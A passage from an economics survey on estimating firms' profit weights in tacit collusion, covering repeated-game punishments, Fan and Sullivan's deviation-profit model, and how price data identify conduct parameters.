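Firms may also punish more gently. *Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments* (Lu and Wright, 2010) studies firms that, roughly speaking, match the lowest price anyone charged in the previous period. When one firm cuts its price slightly, its rival's price stays the same for one period, and then the rival matches the cut permanently. If we average over time, with weight 1 − δ on the first period and δ on the rest, the rival's cut costs the firm δ times its markup on each diverted sale. A firm that puts weight κ on its rival's profit counts a loss of κ times the same markup, so in the running example κ = δ. This calculation requires identical firms but not linear demand.

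| Discount factor δ | κ with price matching | κ with permanent reversion | κ with stick and carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

Lu and Wright find that the best price under matching is always below the monopoly price, however patient the firms are. A small cut from the monopoly price barely reduces profit when the rival matches it, because joint profit is flat at its peak.

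The harshest credible threat supports the highest price, but the evidence collected by Garrod (2012) in *Collusive Price Rigidity under Price-Matching Punishments* suggests that firms do not always choose it. Margaret Slade studied a price war between petrol stations in Vancouver in 1983. She found much delayed price matching, and her estimates gave some support to strategies in which "small deviations lead to small punishments" rather than to a full return to Bertrand-Nash prices. Between 1900 and 1958, small American steel firms believed that the largest producer would match any price that undercut its own. These few cases suggest that permanent reversion is more a convenient assumption than a description of what firms do.

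### When demand goes up and down

The level of demand, a, now varies. In each period it is either 80 or 120, with equal probability and independently of earlier periods. Both firms observe a before they set their prices. Their discount factor is 0.3, and they again threaten to revert permanently to the Bertrand-Nash price for each period's state.

The gain from undercutting is still 0.5625x² in both states, because it does not depend on a. The punishment is also the same in both states, because it falls entirely in the future, when demand is equally likely to be high or low. The firms can therefore sustain the same elevation in both. Since average demand is 100, that elevation is 18.39, as it was with constant demand.

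| | Low demand (a = 80) | High demand (a = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand-Nash price | 53.33 | 80 |
| Highest sustainable price | 71.72 | 98.39 |
| Joint monopoly price | 80 | 120 |
| Sustainable price as a share of the monopoly price | 90% | 82% |
| Implied κ | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The firms follow one strategy throughout, but the profit weight falls from 0.77 to 0.56 when demand is high, so fitting a single κ to their prices would treat a varying weight as constant. If the firms held κ at 0.65 in both states, they would charge 68.05 in the low state and 102.07 in the high state. The high-state price would violate the incentive constraint, because a firm would gain 274 by undercutting it, while the later losses would have a present value of 198.

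Greater patience removes the pattern only gradually. At δ = 0.5 the firms can charge the full monopoly price when demand is low, so κ is 1, but κ is still only 0.85 when demand is high. The persistence of demand matters more than patience. If high demand today makes high demand tomorrow more likely, the punishment also grows when demand is high, and the two weights move closer together. As changes in demand become permanent, both weights approach 0.65.

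The mechanism comes from *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986). Colluding firms are most tempted to cheat when demand is high, so they have to collude less fully in a boom to keep that temptation in check. A longer early version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), sets out the cases. With identical products and constant marginal cost, a cheating firm takes the whole market, which limits the profit each firm can earn without cheating becoming worthwhile. Once demand is high enough for firms to reach that limit, further increases lower the price. If the firms choose quantities and demand is linear, the price keeps rising in the paper's numerical example but falls relative to the monopoly price, as it does in the running example.

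They point out that their result does not always hold. If firms choose quantities, demand has a constant elasticity, and a boom adds the same number of sales at every price, then cheating becomes less tempting in the boom. In such a market, κ could rise with demand.

Rotemberg and Saloner also looked for evidence, because many economists at the time believed that price wars broke out in recessions. They drew on Timothy Bresnahan's study of American cars, which found that competitive pricing fitted the data for 1955 and collusive pricing fitted the data for 1954 and 1956. Car production rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% the next year. In their regressions on cement prices from 1947 to 1981, the real price of cement grew 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more slowly when national output grew one point faster.

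Their third case was the cartel of railways carrying grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Price wars were worst in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and the railways carried more wheat in each of those years than in any of the other four years in the data. Low freight rates would attract wheat, so the shipments alone are weak evidence of high demand. A better measure of demand is how long ice kept rival lake ships from sailing. Between April and December, the Straits of Mackinac were closed for 69, 58 and 61 days in the three war years, against an average of about 45 in the others. That fits the theory, but it is hardly decisive, because the data cover only seven years and the Straits were also closed for 58 days in 1883, a peaceful year. The cement result is even weaker evidence on conduct, because the regressions leave out capacity and other influences on the price.

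Fluctuating costs can also change κ. In Garrod's model, firms match one another's price cuts, and their common cost moves between a low and a high level. If the two levels are close enough, the firms do best by charging the same price at both. If they charged more when cost was high, a firm could cut its price to the low-cost level and face little punishment, because rivals who matched the cut would only be charging what they already charge when cost is low. In the running example, if δ is 0.5 and cost is 0 or 5 with equal chance in each period, the best collusive price is 80.50 in every period. An outsider who knew the costs would calculate a κ of 0.52 in low-cost periods and 0.42 in high-cost periods, even though neither the price nor the strategy had changed.

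### Patient firms and the folk theorem

The formula for κ(δ) gives intermediate weights only when δ is below δ*, which is 0.53 in the running example. Real firms have much higher discount factors. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a discount factor of 0.53 would mean 13 years between pricing decisions, and 0.3 would mean almost 25. Unless there is a large chance each period that the market will disappear, firms that set prices annually or weekly are well above the threshold, and the best price they can sustain under permanent reversion is the monopoly price.

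Above δ*, patience no longer determines κ. Every price from the Bertrand-Nash level up to the monopoly level satisfies the incentive constraint, and each implies its own κ between zero and one. The general version of this result is the folk theorem. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, states it in slightly simplified form as the claim that sufficiently patient firms playing a trigger strategy can sustain any division of monopoly profits that gives every firm more than it would earn in the one-period game.

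The difficulty also arises below δ*, where κ(δ) corresponds to the highest sustainable price but the firms might settle on a lower one. Pfaffermayr therefore treats the implied parameter as an upper bound. Treating it as a prediction requires assuming that firms always find and choose the most profitable outcome available to them.

Farrell thinks the theory is least helpful at this step. An equilibrium assumes that each firm already knows what the others will do, so the repeated game explains why firms would stick to a common understanding but not how they reach one. In one of Farrell's examples, one firm intends to retaliate against any price below $100 and the other against any price below $101. The first charges $100 in good faith, the second sees this as cheating, and a price war follows after one period. The firms could clear up the confusion by talking, but laws against price-fixing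 forbid that.

If patient firms have an intermediate κ, something other than impatience must be holding the price down, perhaps poor monitoring. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, firms cannot see whether a rival has cheated, and they start a price war when the market looks suspiciously weak. Some wars therefore start by bad luck, when no one has cheated. An industry that spent half its time at the monopoly price of 100 and half at 66.67 would have an average price of 83.33, which corresponds to a weight of 0.6, even though no firm ever charged that price.

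Coordination may also stop short of a price of 100. Two firms that have reached 85 through a long series of cautious price rises may prefer to stay there rather than risk a misunderstanding on the way to 100. Legal risk also discourages the last price rises, which add little profit. In the running example, going from 88.89 to 100 raises each firm's profit by only 62 per period. If that increase added more than 62 per period to each firm's expected penalties, the firms would do better to stop at 88.89, which corresponds to a weight of 0.75. Firms with different costs may also disagree about which price to aim for.

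A weight of 0.75 is compatible with both explanations, but they differ in how κ would respond to a change. If impatience sets the limit, faster price adjustment raises κ along the curve in the first table. If the firms stop at 88.89 because they fear an investigation, making them more patient would not change κ.

### Deriving conjectures from dynamic games

Economists had attempted similar derivations for conjectural variations, to answer the objection that a firm's belief about its rival's reaction is arbitrary. Luís Cabral's *Conjectural Variations as a Reduced Form* (1995) uses punishments, as the profit-weight calculation above does. In its model, firms choose quantities of the same product, demand is linear, and if one firm deviates, the others reduce its profit to zero for a number of periods. Escrihuela-Villar describes the correspondence between this game and a conjectural variation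 as exact.

The reason is easiest to see with a one-period punishment. Let Z be the margin that a firm would earn on its first unit, given what its rivals produce. If each extra unit lowers the price by 1, the firm's best deviation earns Z²/4, and its profit from producing q is q(Z − q). To deter cheating, the firms need

(1 + δ) × q(Z − q) ≥ Z²/4.

The lowest output that satisfies this is a fixed fraction of Z that depends only on δ. A firm with a conjecture of λ also produces a fixed fraction of Z, 1/(2 + λ). For a given δ, one value of λ therefore reproduces the collusive output at every level of demand. With two firms, λ rises from 0, the Cournot value, to 1, the monopoly value, as δ rises from 0 to one eighth.

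The result is this simple only if profit during the punishment is zero, demand is linear, and the firms choose the most profitable outcome that the threat supports. Pfaffermayr keeps linear demand but lets firms set prices and use stick-and-carrot punishments. The conjecture is then no longer constant because it depends on the equilibrium prices, and firms with unequal costs need unequal conjectures.

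Dockner (1992), in *A Dynamic Theory of Conjectural Variations*, uses a different model, without punishment. Two firms sell the same product over an unlimited future, and each pays a cost whenever it changes its output, for example by building or closing a plant. Each firm chooses how fast to expand or contract based only on current outputs. The market settles into a steady state that matches the outcome of a one-period model in which each firm has a particular conjecture about the other. The conjecture comes from the rival's actual behaviour over time, so neither firm is mistaken.

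With linear demand and quadratic costs, though, the conjecture is negative. If one firm cuts its output to raise the price, its rival gradually expands in response. This undoes part of the price increase, so restricting output is less profitable than it would be if the rival kept its output fixed. As Dockner explains, the result is more competitive than the Cournot outcome. By Escrihuela-Villar's equivalence for identical firms, this corresponds to a negative profit weight on the rival. The result depends on firms responding to each other over time. If both commit at the start to a complete plan of future output, the steady state is the Cournot outcome and the conjecture is zero. The conjecture also approaches zero if changing output becomes very expensive, because the rival then hardly reacts.

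The sign can differ in other markets. Jun and Vives (2004), in *Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly*, study a general model of two firms with adjustment costs and find that the sign depends on whether an increase in a firm's price or output helps or hurts its rival, and on whether the rival later responds with a move in the same direction or the opposite one. A higher price helps the rival, and if the rival later responds by raising its price too, each firm has a reason to charge more than the Bertrand-Nash price. An outsider would then measure a positive κ even though neither firm is threatening to punish the other.

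## Why general repeated games do not reduce to a profit weight

The formula that converts a discount factor into a profit weight requires two identical firms and linear demand. Most real competitors have different costs and products, and face nonlinear demand. Black and colleagues tried to derive a weight for such firms from how colluding firms divide their profits, and Fan and Sullivan tried to derive one from the threat that stops firms from undercutting each other.

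### Weights from an agreed division of profits

Black and colleagues suppose that the firms in a market have agreed, openly or tacitly, on how much each should earn, and that the agreement is efficient. Imagine that firm 1 could choose both firms' prices, as long as firm 2 still earned at least its agreed profit, π₂*. If the agreement is efficient, firm 1 can't improve on the current prices, because an improvement would leave firm 1 better off and firm 2 no worse off. The same holds with the firms' roles reversed. Conversely, if neither firm could gain by choosing both prices under this restriction, the agreement is efficient. This is their first proposition, and it holds for any number of firms.

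Firm 1's problem amounts to maximising

π₁ + θ₁₂(π₂ − π₂*).

Here θ₁₂, a Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which firm 1 would gain from a cut in firm 2's allotment. Firm 1 is choosing two prices, so it has two conditions to satisfy:

∂π₁/∂p₁ + θ₁₂ × ∂π₂/∂p₁ = 0

∂π₁/∂p₂ + θ₁₂ × ∂π₂/∂p₂ = 0.

If each firm sets only its own price, as it does in reality, the upper line is firm 1's pricing condition in a profit-weight model with κ₁₂ = θ₁₂. Dividing the lower line by θ₁₂ gives firm 2's pricing condition with κ₂₁ = 1/θ₁₂. Profit weights can therefore describe an efficient settlement exactly, even if the firms have unequal costs and curved demand.

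Black and colleagues also ask where the allotted profits might come from. One possibility is a bargain. Let πᴺ be the profit that a firm would earn in the Bertrand-Nash outcome, and let α₁ and α₂ be the firms' bargaining abilities, which add up to one. In the asymmetric version of John Nash's bargaining solution, the firms choose prices to maximise

(π₁ − π₁ᴺ)^α₁ × (π₂ − π₂ᴺ)^α₂.

The weight that firm 1 puts on firm 2's profit is then

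κ₁₂ = [α₂/(π₂ − π₂ᴺ)] ÷ [α₁/(π₁ − π₁ᴺ)].

With the efficient weights of 0.8 and 1.25 in the running example, firm 1 gains 917 over the Bertrand-Nash outcome and firm 2 only 151. Firm 2 has the larger weight because it gains less. The formula gives bargaining abilities of about 0.88 for firm 1 and 0.12 for firm 2.

Black and colleagues prove that every efficient outcome in which all firms earn more than their Bertrand-Nash profits matches some set of bargaining abilities. This limits the value of the bargaining interpretation, because no such outcome could count against it. Black and colleagues also mention a simpler rule that firms might reach without talking, dividing the collusive profit in the same proportions as the Bertrand-Nash profit.

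The efficiency assumption is testable because it requires the weights to be reciprocal. With five firms, the four weights that one firm puts on its rivals determine the other 16. A common weight below one violates reciprocity, so the proposition justifies full collusion with various ways of sharing the proceeds, but not the partial collusion that a common κ of 0.5 is supposed to describe.

### Adding the temptation to cheat

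Real cartels can fall well short of the joint monopoly outcome. In *Analyzing Collusion Using Set-Identified Marginal Cost Functions*, Mizuta and Nishiwaki (2025) studied a Japanese cement cartel of the 1980s that the authorities later uncovered. They found that neither of two standard tests favoured joint-profit maximisation.

Black and colleagues allow for this in a second version of their model, in which the firms can only choose outcomes that no firm wants to undercut. This adds a constraint for each rival to each firm's problem, and each constraint has its own multiplier. The resulting pricing condition still includes the rival's profit, but it also includes the profit the rival could earn by undercutting. A firm therefore has, in their words, "a negative stake in the profits rivals would earn if they deviated".

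They still call the outcome a virtual stakes equilibrium, but each firm's attitude to each rival now takes two numbers to describe, and the second multiplies a profit that no firm earns. Their proposed estimation methods cover only firms patient enough for the second number to be zero.

Fan and Sullivan put the negative stake at the centre of their model. Two firms compete in every period and can observe each other's past prices. If either undercuts, both return to Bertrand-Nash prices. Among the outcomes that this threat can sustain, the firms choose the one that maximises

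ω₁π₁ + ω₂π₂,

where ω₁ and ω₂ represent bargaining power. Firm 2's incentive constraint is

π₂ + V₂ ≥ π₂ᵈ + V₂ᴺ.

The deviation profit, π₂ᵈ, is the most firm 2 could earn this period by undercutting. V₂ is the present value of its future profits if collusion continues, and V₂ᴺ is their value if the firms return to Bertrand-Nash prices. Firm 1 faces a similar constraint, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the Lagrange multipliers on the two constraints. A firm's γ is zero when it does not want to undercut, and positive when only the threat of a return to Bertrand-Nash prices stops it.

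Suppose the firms consider a small increase in p₁. It changes both firms' current profits, and these enter the objective and the constraints alike. The future values V and Vᴺ stay the same, because today's prices do not alter later demand or costs. Firm 1's own deviation profit also stays the same, since a firm that undercuts abandons its collusive price anyway. But π₂ᵈ rises, because firm 2 would have a more expensive rival to undercut. At the best p₁ these effects cancel out:

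(ω₁ + γ₁) × ∂π₁/∂p₁ + (ω₂ + γ₂) × ∂π₂/∂p₁ − γ₂ × ∂π₂ᵈ/∂p₁ = 0.

Dividing by ω₁ + γ₁ gives Fan and Sullivan's pricing condition:

∂π₁/∂p₁ + λ₁₂ × ∂π₂/∂p₁ − ρ₂λ₁₂ × ∂π₂ᵈ/∂p₁ = 0,

where

λ₁₂ = (ω₂ + γ₂)/(ω₁ + γ₁) and ρ₂ = γ₂/(ω₂ + γ₂).

Without the last term, this would be the profit-weight model with κ₁₂ = λ₁₂. The last term arises because a higher p₁ makes cheating more attractive to firm 2, so the firms must keep p₁ lower than they would otherwise like.

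With a δ of 0.3, the firms in the running example each charge 85.06. At that price, raising p₁ reduces firm 1's profit at a rate of 27.59 per unit, while raising firm 2's profit by 42.53 per unit and its deviation profit by 35.63 per unit. The firms are identical, so λ₁₂ is 1, and the three effects balance when ρ₂ is 0.42. The profit-weight model includes only the first two effects, which balance when κ is 27.59/42.53, or 0.65.

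### What λ and ρ measure

λ₁₂ looks like a profit weight, but λ₂₁ is its reciprocal, so Fan and Sullivan's objection to reading reciprocal weights as a measure of collusion applies to it. Besides bargaining power, it reflects which firm is more tempted to cheat. For identical firms with equal bargaining power it stays at 1 whether they barely collude or charge the full monopoly price.

| Discount factor δ | Price in the running example | λ | ρ | Implied κ |
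|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.66 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 85.06 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 98.04 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

More collusion means a lower ρ, which falls from 1 when δ is zero to 0 once the firms can sustain the monopoly price. But Fan and Sullivan advise against ranking industries by ρ, because it also depends on demand, the firms' costs and the number of firms. They introduced it to estimate marginal costs correctly.

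Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, had already derived a similar condition for identical firms that choose quantities. In this condition, each firm takes full account of how its output affects its rivals' revenue, as a monopolist would, and a separate term reflects the temptation to cheat. Partial collusion therefore changes the size of that term and leaves the weight on rivals at one. Because the term is the same for every firm in a given period, Puller proposes estimating a constant for each period to absorb it. This proposal responds to Kenneth Corts's 1999 critique of the standard estimates.

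Puller adds that one constant per period would still be enough if the firms were unequal, because only one firm's incentive constraint binds. In price competition, both constraints can bind. Suppose firm 2 in the running example has a marginal cost of 40 while firm 1's remains zero. At a δ of 0.3, the sustainable prices with the highest total profit are 89.04 for firm 1 and 103.58 for firm 2. Firm 1 could gain 173 by undercutting and firm 2 could gain 128. Each gain exactly equals the present value of that firm's later losses, so both constraints bind.

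The next table compares three such markets. The firms follow the same strategy in all three, and demand and δ (0.3) are also the same. Only firm 2's cost differs between the markets, and it stays constant over time in each.

| Firm 2's cost | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | λ₁₂ | Implied κ₁₂ | Implied κ₂₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.06 | 85.06 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 87.11 | 94.38 | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
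| 40 | 89.04 | 103.58 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

As firm 2's cost rises, κ₁₂ rises and κ₂₁ falls. Firm 2 earns less when its cost is high, so it has less to lose from a price war, and the firms have to keep its price closer to the level it would choose for itself. The weights therefore change without any change in the firms' attitudes toward each other. A researcher who fitted one pair of weights to all three markets would estimate the wrong costs in at least two of them.

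### When a single weight is enough

We can rewrite Fan and Sullivan's condition so that it looks like the profit-weight model. The weight is then

κ₁₂ = λ₁₂ × (1 − ρ₂R₂),

where R₂ is the effect of p₁ on firm 2's deviation profit divided by its effect on firm 2's actual profit. This is always possible for one market at one moment. The trouble starts when a researcher has data on many markets and wants a single κ₁₂ for all of them.

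Fan and Sullivan assume that firms treat all their markets as one relationship, so that cheating in one leads to punishment in all of them. The idea comes from a 1990 paper by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston on firms that compete in several markets. Under this assumption, each firm has a single incentive constraint per period, and λ and ρ take the same values in every market, although they can change over time. But R₂ generally still varies from market to market, and κ₁₂ varies with it.

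They found one case in which R₂ is constant. Two firms with the same marginal cost choose quantities of an identical product, and demand is linear. Let the price be a − b(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the firms' outputs, and let cost be zero. Each firm then produces a fixed multiple of a/b, and so would a firm that cheated. When a or b changes, the deviation and the collusive outcome change in the same proportion, so R₂ stays put. With equal bargaining power, solving their equations gives

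κ = 2(1 − ρ)/(2 + ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, κ is 0.4 in every such market, whatever its size. Fan and Sullivan write that "this is the only example we can find". The example is close to the setting in which Cabral found an exact match between punishments and a conjectural variation.

They also state that the equivalence fails when firms set prices for differentiated products. The running example is consistent with this, even though κ stays at 0.65 when the demand level a doubles permanently, because a is the only thing that changes. With linear demand and zero cost, R₂ is the price a cheating firm would charge divided by the collusive price, here 71.26/85.06, or 0.84. Doubling a doubles both prices, so R₂ does not change.

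The implied profit weight, κ, does change with the diversion ratio. Suppose the two identical firms compete in three markets with diversion ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and treat the markets as one relationship with a ρ of 0.42. The implied κ is 0.61 in the first market, 0.65 in the second and 0.68 in the third, so a single weight for all three would be slightly wrong. The profit weight is a decent approximation for equal firms with linear demand, but the errors are larger when firms are unequal or demand is curved.

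### How large the errors can be

Fan and Sullivan simulated price competition with both complications. Two firms, each with one product, compete in 100 separate markets where consumers choose according to a logit model. The products differ in quality and cost from one market to the next. For each of ten discount factors between 0 and 0.45, they solved for the collusive prices. Then, treating costs as unobserved, they used prices and market shares to estimate each firm's marginal cost in three ways: assuming Bertrand-Nash pricing, fitting a profit-weight model, and fitting their own model. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated costs for seven of the ten discount factors.

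| Discount factor δ | Bertrand-Nash | Profit weights | Fan and Sullivan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 8.98 | 3.16 | 1.53 |
| 0.25 | 34.47 | 24.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 55.83 | 28.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.35 | 91.79 | 6.63 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | 103.26 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The true marginal cost averages about 4.5 in these markets. At a δ of 0.25, the profit-weight model's typical error in estimating that cost is 4.9 (the square root of 24.20), which is larger than the average cost itself. Fan and Sullivan's model has a typical error of about 0.4 at the same δ. Because the researcher knows the price, any error in the cost produces an equal and opposite error in the markup.

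The profit-weight model works well when the correct weight is 0 or 1 in every market, but it fails in between, the only region where a fractional weight is needed. In the middle of the range it is still more accurate than assuming Bertrand-Nash pricing, but at a δ of 0.05 it is less accurate, with an error of 1.62 against 0.86. The extra parameter can increase the error because the researcher can't observe true costs, so the estimation method can't choose the weight that brings estimated costs closest to them. Instead, it chooses the weight that leaves the unexplained part of cost unrelated to variables such as market size and the rival's costs. When no single weight is right for all markets, the one that comes closest to meeting this condition may be further from the truth than a weight of zero.

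The comparison favored Fan and Sullivan's model, because they generated the prices from the same repeated game that their pricing condition describes. They say they expected their model to do at least as well as the profit weight. The simulated markets also differ a great deal. Consumers would pay 18 more, or four times the average marginal cost, for a product with the best observable characteristics than for one with the worst. R₂ varies widely across markets like these. A single weight would probably cause less error in an industry whose markets were more alike.

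The discount factors are another reason for caution. Once the discount factor δ reaches 0.45, the simulated firms can charge the full monopoly price, and the two models nearly agree. The profit-weight model therefore makes large errors only at discount factors far below those of most real firms.

### What the richer model leaves out

Fan and Sullivan's condition holds for several different repeated games. To use it, a researcher doesn't need to know the discount factor or whether a price war would last five periods or forever, because these affect the values of λ and ρ but not the form of the equation.

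Other repeated games do not reduce to a profit weight. Firms must be able to see whether a rival has cheated, which rules out Green and Porter's price wars that begin by mistake. If firms could not be sure, a firm's price today would also affect the chance of a price war tomorrow, and the equation has no term for that. Today's prices must not change future demand or costs either, which excludes products that people buy out of habit. Demand and cost conditions can fluctuate but cannot follow a permanent trend. The punishment must be a return to Bertrand-Nash prices, which excludes both harsher stick-and-carrot threats and the price matching that Slade found among Vancouver's petrol stations.

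The model also assumes that the firms collude as fully as the threat allows. Suppose two very patient firms in the running example raise their prices only to 88.89 because they fear an investigation. Neither is tempted to undercut, so both multipliers are zero and the model predicts a price of 100. A researcher who fitted the model to the observed price would obtain a ρ of 0.31 and wrongly conclude that the firms are impatient, with a δ of about 0.36. Fan and Sullivan say they can relax the assumption but leave the proof to a later version of the paper.

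Fan and Sullivan also have not shown how the model performs on real data. The abstract of their 2017 draft announces an application to airlines, but the empirical section contains only a note that it is still to come. The abstract of the 2018 version, *Estimate Markups with a Flexible Supply Model*, mentions only the simulations. The airline application reappears in the abstract for a 2020 American Economic Association conference session, *Empirical Models of Tacit Collusion*. RePEc's bibliography of Fan's work, *Ying Fan*, runs to 2025 and lists the 2018 version but no journal publication. The evidence that the deviation-profit term matters comes from theory and simulated markets, and nearly all the published estimates for real industries use the simpler weight.

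## What price data must contain to reveal the weight

To estimate a profit weight, a researcher has to separate each price into marginal cost and markup. Suppose the firms do set prices with a constant κ, which avoids the complications of repeated games, and the researcher knows the demand equations from how buyers responded when past cost changes moved prices. The same prices and sales can still fit a range of weights.

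### One price fits many weights

In the running example, the pricing condition gives the marginal cost that each weight requires:

c = p − q/(1 − 0.5κ).

Suppose each firm charges 80 and sells 60 units.

| Weight κ | Markup | Marginal cost required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 68.57 | 11.43 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 96 | −16 |
| 1 | 120 | −40 |

Every row fits the observed price and sales exactly, so the explanations are observationally equivalent. Ten years of weekly data would not help if demand and cost never changed, because each week would repeat the same equation with the same two unknowns.

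Outside information about cost narrows the range. Marginal cost can't normally be negative, which rules out any weight above 0.5. If taxes and ingredients come to at least 10 per unit, κ is at most 0.29. If the researcher is also confident that cost is no more than 15, κ is at least 0.15.

### Changes in the level of demand

Suppose now that the demand level, a, varies between markets, while the true weight is 0.5 and the true cost is zero.

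| Demand level a | Price | Sales per firm | Cost required if κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 120 | 96 | 72 | 24 |

In each row, the cost in the last column is one third of sales. If a firm's marginal cost were one third of its output, perhaps because busy plants pay for overtime, it would charge exactly these prices with a weight of zero. Weights between 0 and 0.5 also fit these prices if marginal cost rises more slowly with output. At κ = 0.25, for example, marginal cost would have to be 0.19 times output.

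A researcher who knows that marginal cost does not depend on output can reject all of these alternatives, because only κ = 0.5 gives the same cost in every row. Identifying the weight therefore depends heavily on the assumption of constant marginal cost. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* makes the same assumption and warns that conclusions can be misleading if costs vary with output.

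Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, explained the same difficulty for identical products. In that model, output satisfies

P + θQP′ = marginal cost,

where P is the market price, Q is total output and P′ is the change in price per extra unit of output. The conduct parameter θ is 0 if firms take the market price as given, 1 if they act as a perfect cartel, and 1/n if n equal firms compete as in Cournot's model. Suppose P′ is −1 and marginal cost is 10 + βQ. The price is then 10 + (β + θ)Q. As demand rises and falls, the researcher can see how price moves with output and work out β + θ, but can't tell a steep cost curve from market power.

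### Changes in where customers go

Bresnahan's solution was to use changes in how sensitive demand is to price, called demand rotations, as well as changes in the level of demand. Income might shift the level, while the price of a substitute good might change the slope. If the demand curve pivots around the current price and output, firms that take the price as given keep their output the same, because the price still equals marginal cost at that output. A cartel changes its output, because the new slope alters the revenue it would gain from selling one more unit.

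A similar pivot can reveal the weight when firms set prices for differentiated products. Suppose the two products in the running example become less alike, and the cross-price coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The demand level also rises from 100 to 108, so each firm would still sell 60 units if both charged 80. With κ = 0 and a marginal cost of one third of output, the firms keep charging 80, because each loses as many customers as before when it raises its price, and where they go doesn't affect its decision. With κ = 0.5 and zero cost, the price falls to 77.14, because fewer of the lost customers now go to the rival, whose profit each firm partly counts.

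Demand in real markets rarely pivots so conveniently, but an ordinary rotation is enough if the researcher has also seen the demand level vary. If the level stays at 100 and the cross-price coefficient falls to 0.4, the true weight of 0.5 and zero cost give a price of 71.43 and sales of 57.14. If κ were zero, marginal cost would have to be 14.29 to produce that price. But the cost curve that fit the earlier markets under κ = 0 gives 19.05 at that output, so it cannot explain the new price.

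No other cost curve can make it fit the data. In a market with the original coefficient of 0.5 and a demand level of 95.24, each firm would also sell 57.14 units, at a price of 76.19. The next table shows the marginal cost that each weight requires in these two markets.

| Weight κ | Cost required, coefficient 0.5 | Cost required, coefficient 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.05 | 14.29 |
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.94 |
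| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −15.24 | −10.20 |
| 1 | −38.10 | −23.81 |

Output is the same in both markets, so marginal cost must be the same too, whatever the shape of the cost curve. Only a weight of 0.5 satisfies this.

The argument works only if both the demand level and the cross-price coefficient change. If the demand level stayed at 100 and only the cross-price coefficient varied, a weight of zero would again fit perfectly, with a marginal cost of 2q − 100. This marginal cost is odd because it is negative at any output below 50, but the prices and sales alone would not rule it out.

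### The general result for differentiated products

Bresnahan thought the logic would probably still hold for differentiated products. Berry and Haile (2014), in *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data*, extended it to a general model in which consumers' tastes can differ in many ways, products can have qualities the researcher can't see, and cost functions can take any shape and include hidden shocks.

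Once the researcher knows demand, any assumption about conduct implies a marginal cost for every product in every market. If the assumption is right, those costs vary only with things that affect cost, such as output and input prices, but if it is wrong, they usually also vary with things that should not affect cost, such as the range of products a rival sells. The two costs in the first row of the last table, 19.05 and 14.29, are a small example.

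Hidden cost shocks make the comparison harder. If firm 1's cost fell in the market where the products became less alike, the lower cost would reduce its price, and the researcher would misjudge κ. The researcher therefore needs an instrument, a variable that moves markups or prices but is unrelated to unobserved cost or demand shocks. With a valid instrument, the hidden shocks average out across many markets.

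The instrument must also change markups by different amounts under the competing explanations. A variable that raised the markup by 5 under both κ = 0 and κ = 0.5 could not help distinguish between them, even if it predicted prices well.

Differentiated products offer more of this variation than identical ones because each has its own price and its own set of close substitutes. Villas-Boas and Hellerstein (2006) found a similar advantage in a model with separate conduct parameters for manufacturers and the retailers they sell through. They relied on nonlinear demand to recover the parameters when products were identical, but linear demand was enough when products were differentiated, except where markups never varied or where single-product firms had exclusive dealers.

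Extra variation also lets a researcher check whether conduct is constant. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Testable implications for the Bresnahan-Lau model of market competition*, work out which patterns of price and output are consistent with a fixed θ. One of their conditions is that every pair of demand shifters must yield the same result. They point out that applied studies had used the model widely without checking this. In the running example, a researcher could make a similar check by finding a market with a cross-price coefficient of 0.3 and seeing whether a weight of 0.5 still gave a cost of zero.

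### Why a full matrix of weights is harder

So far there has been one common κ, but suppose firm 1 has two rivals and may put a different weight on each one's profit. For each customer firm 1 loses, firm 2 and firm 3 each gain an average of 10 in profit. Weights of 0.6 on firm 2 and zero on firm 3 add 6 to firm 1's markup, and so do weights of 0.3 on each. If the two rivals' gains always rise and fall together, the researcher can estimate only the sum of the weights.

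The researcher can tell the two pairs of weights apart only if something changes the profit diverted to one rival and not the other. If the profit diverted to firm 2 rose to 20 while that diverted to firm 3 stayed at 10, the first pair of weights would add 12 to the markup and the second would add 9. With five firms, each firm's pricing equation contains four such weights, so the researcher needs at least four separate sources of variation for each equation, and more if marginal cost depends on output.

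Nevo (1998), in *Identification of the oligopoly solution concept in a differentiated-products industry*, examined this problem for conjectural variations and concluded that the requirements are "hard to satisfy in practice". Nevo's alternative was to compare a few fully specified models. Researchers who still want to estimate a weight often assume one κ for every pair of suspected colluders and zero for all other pairs. The data can then identify κ only if the researcher has suspected the right firms.

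### Usable sources of variation

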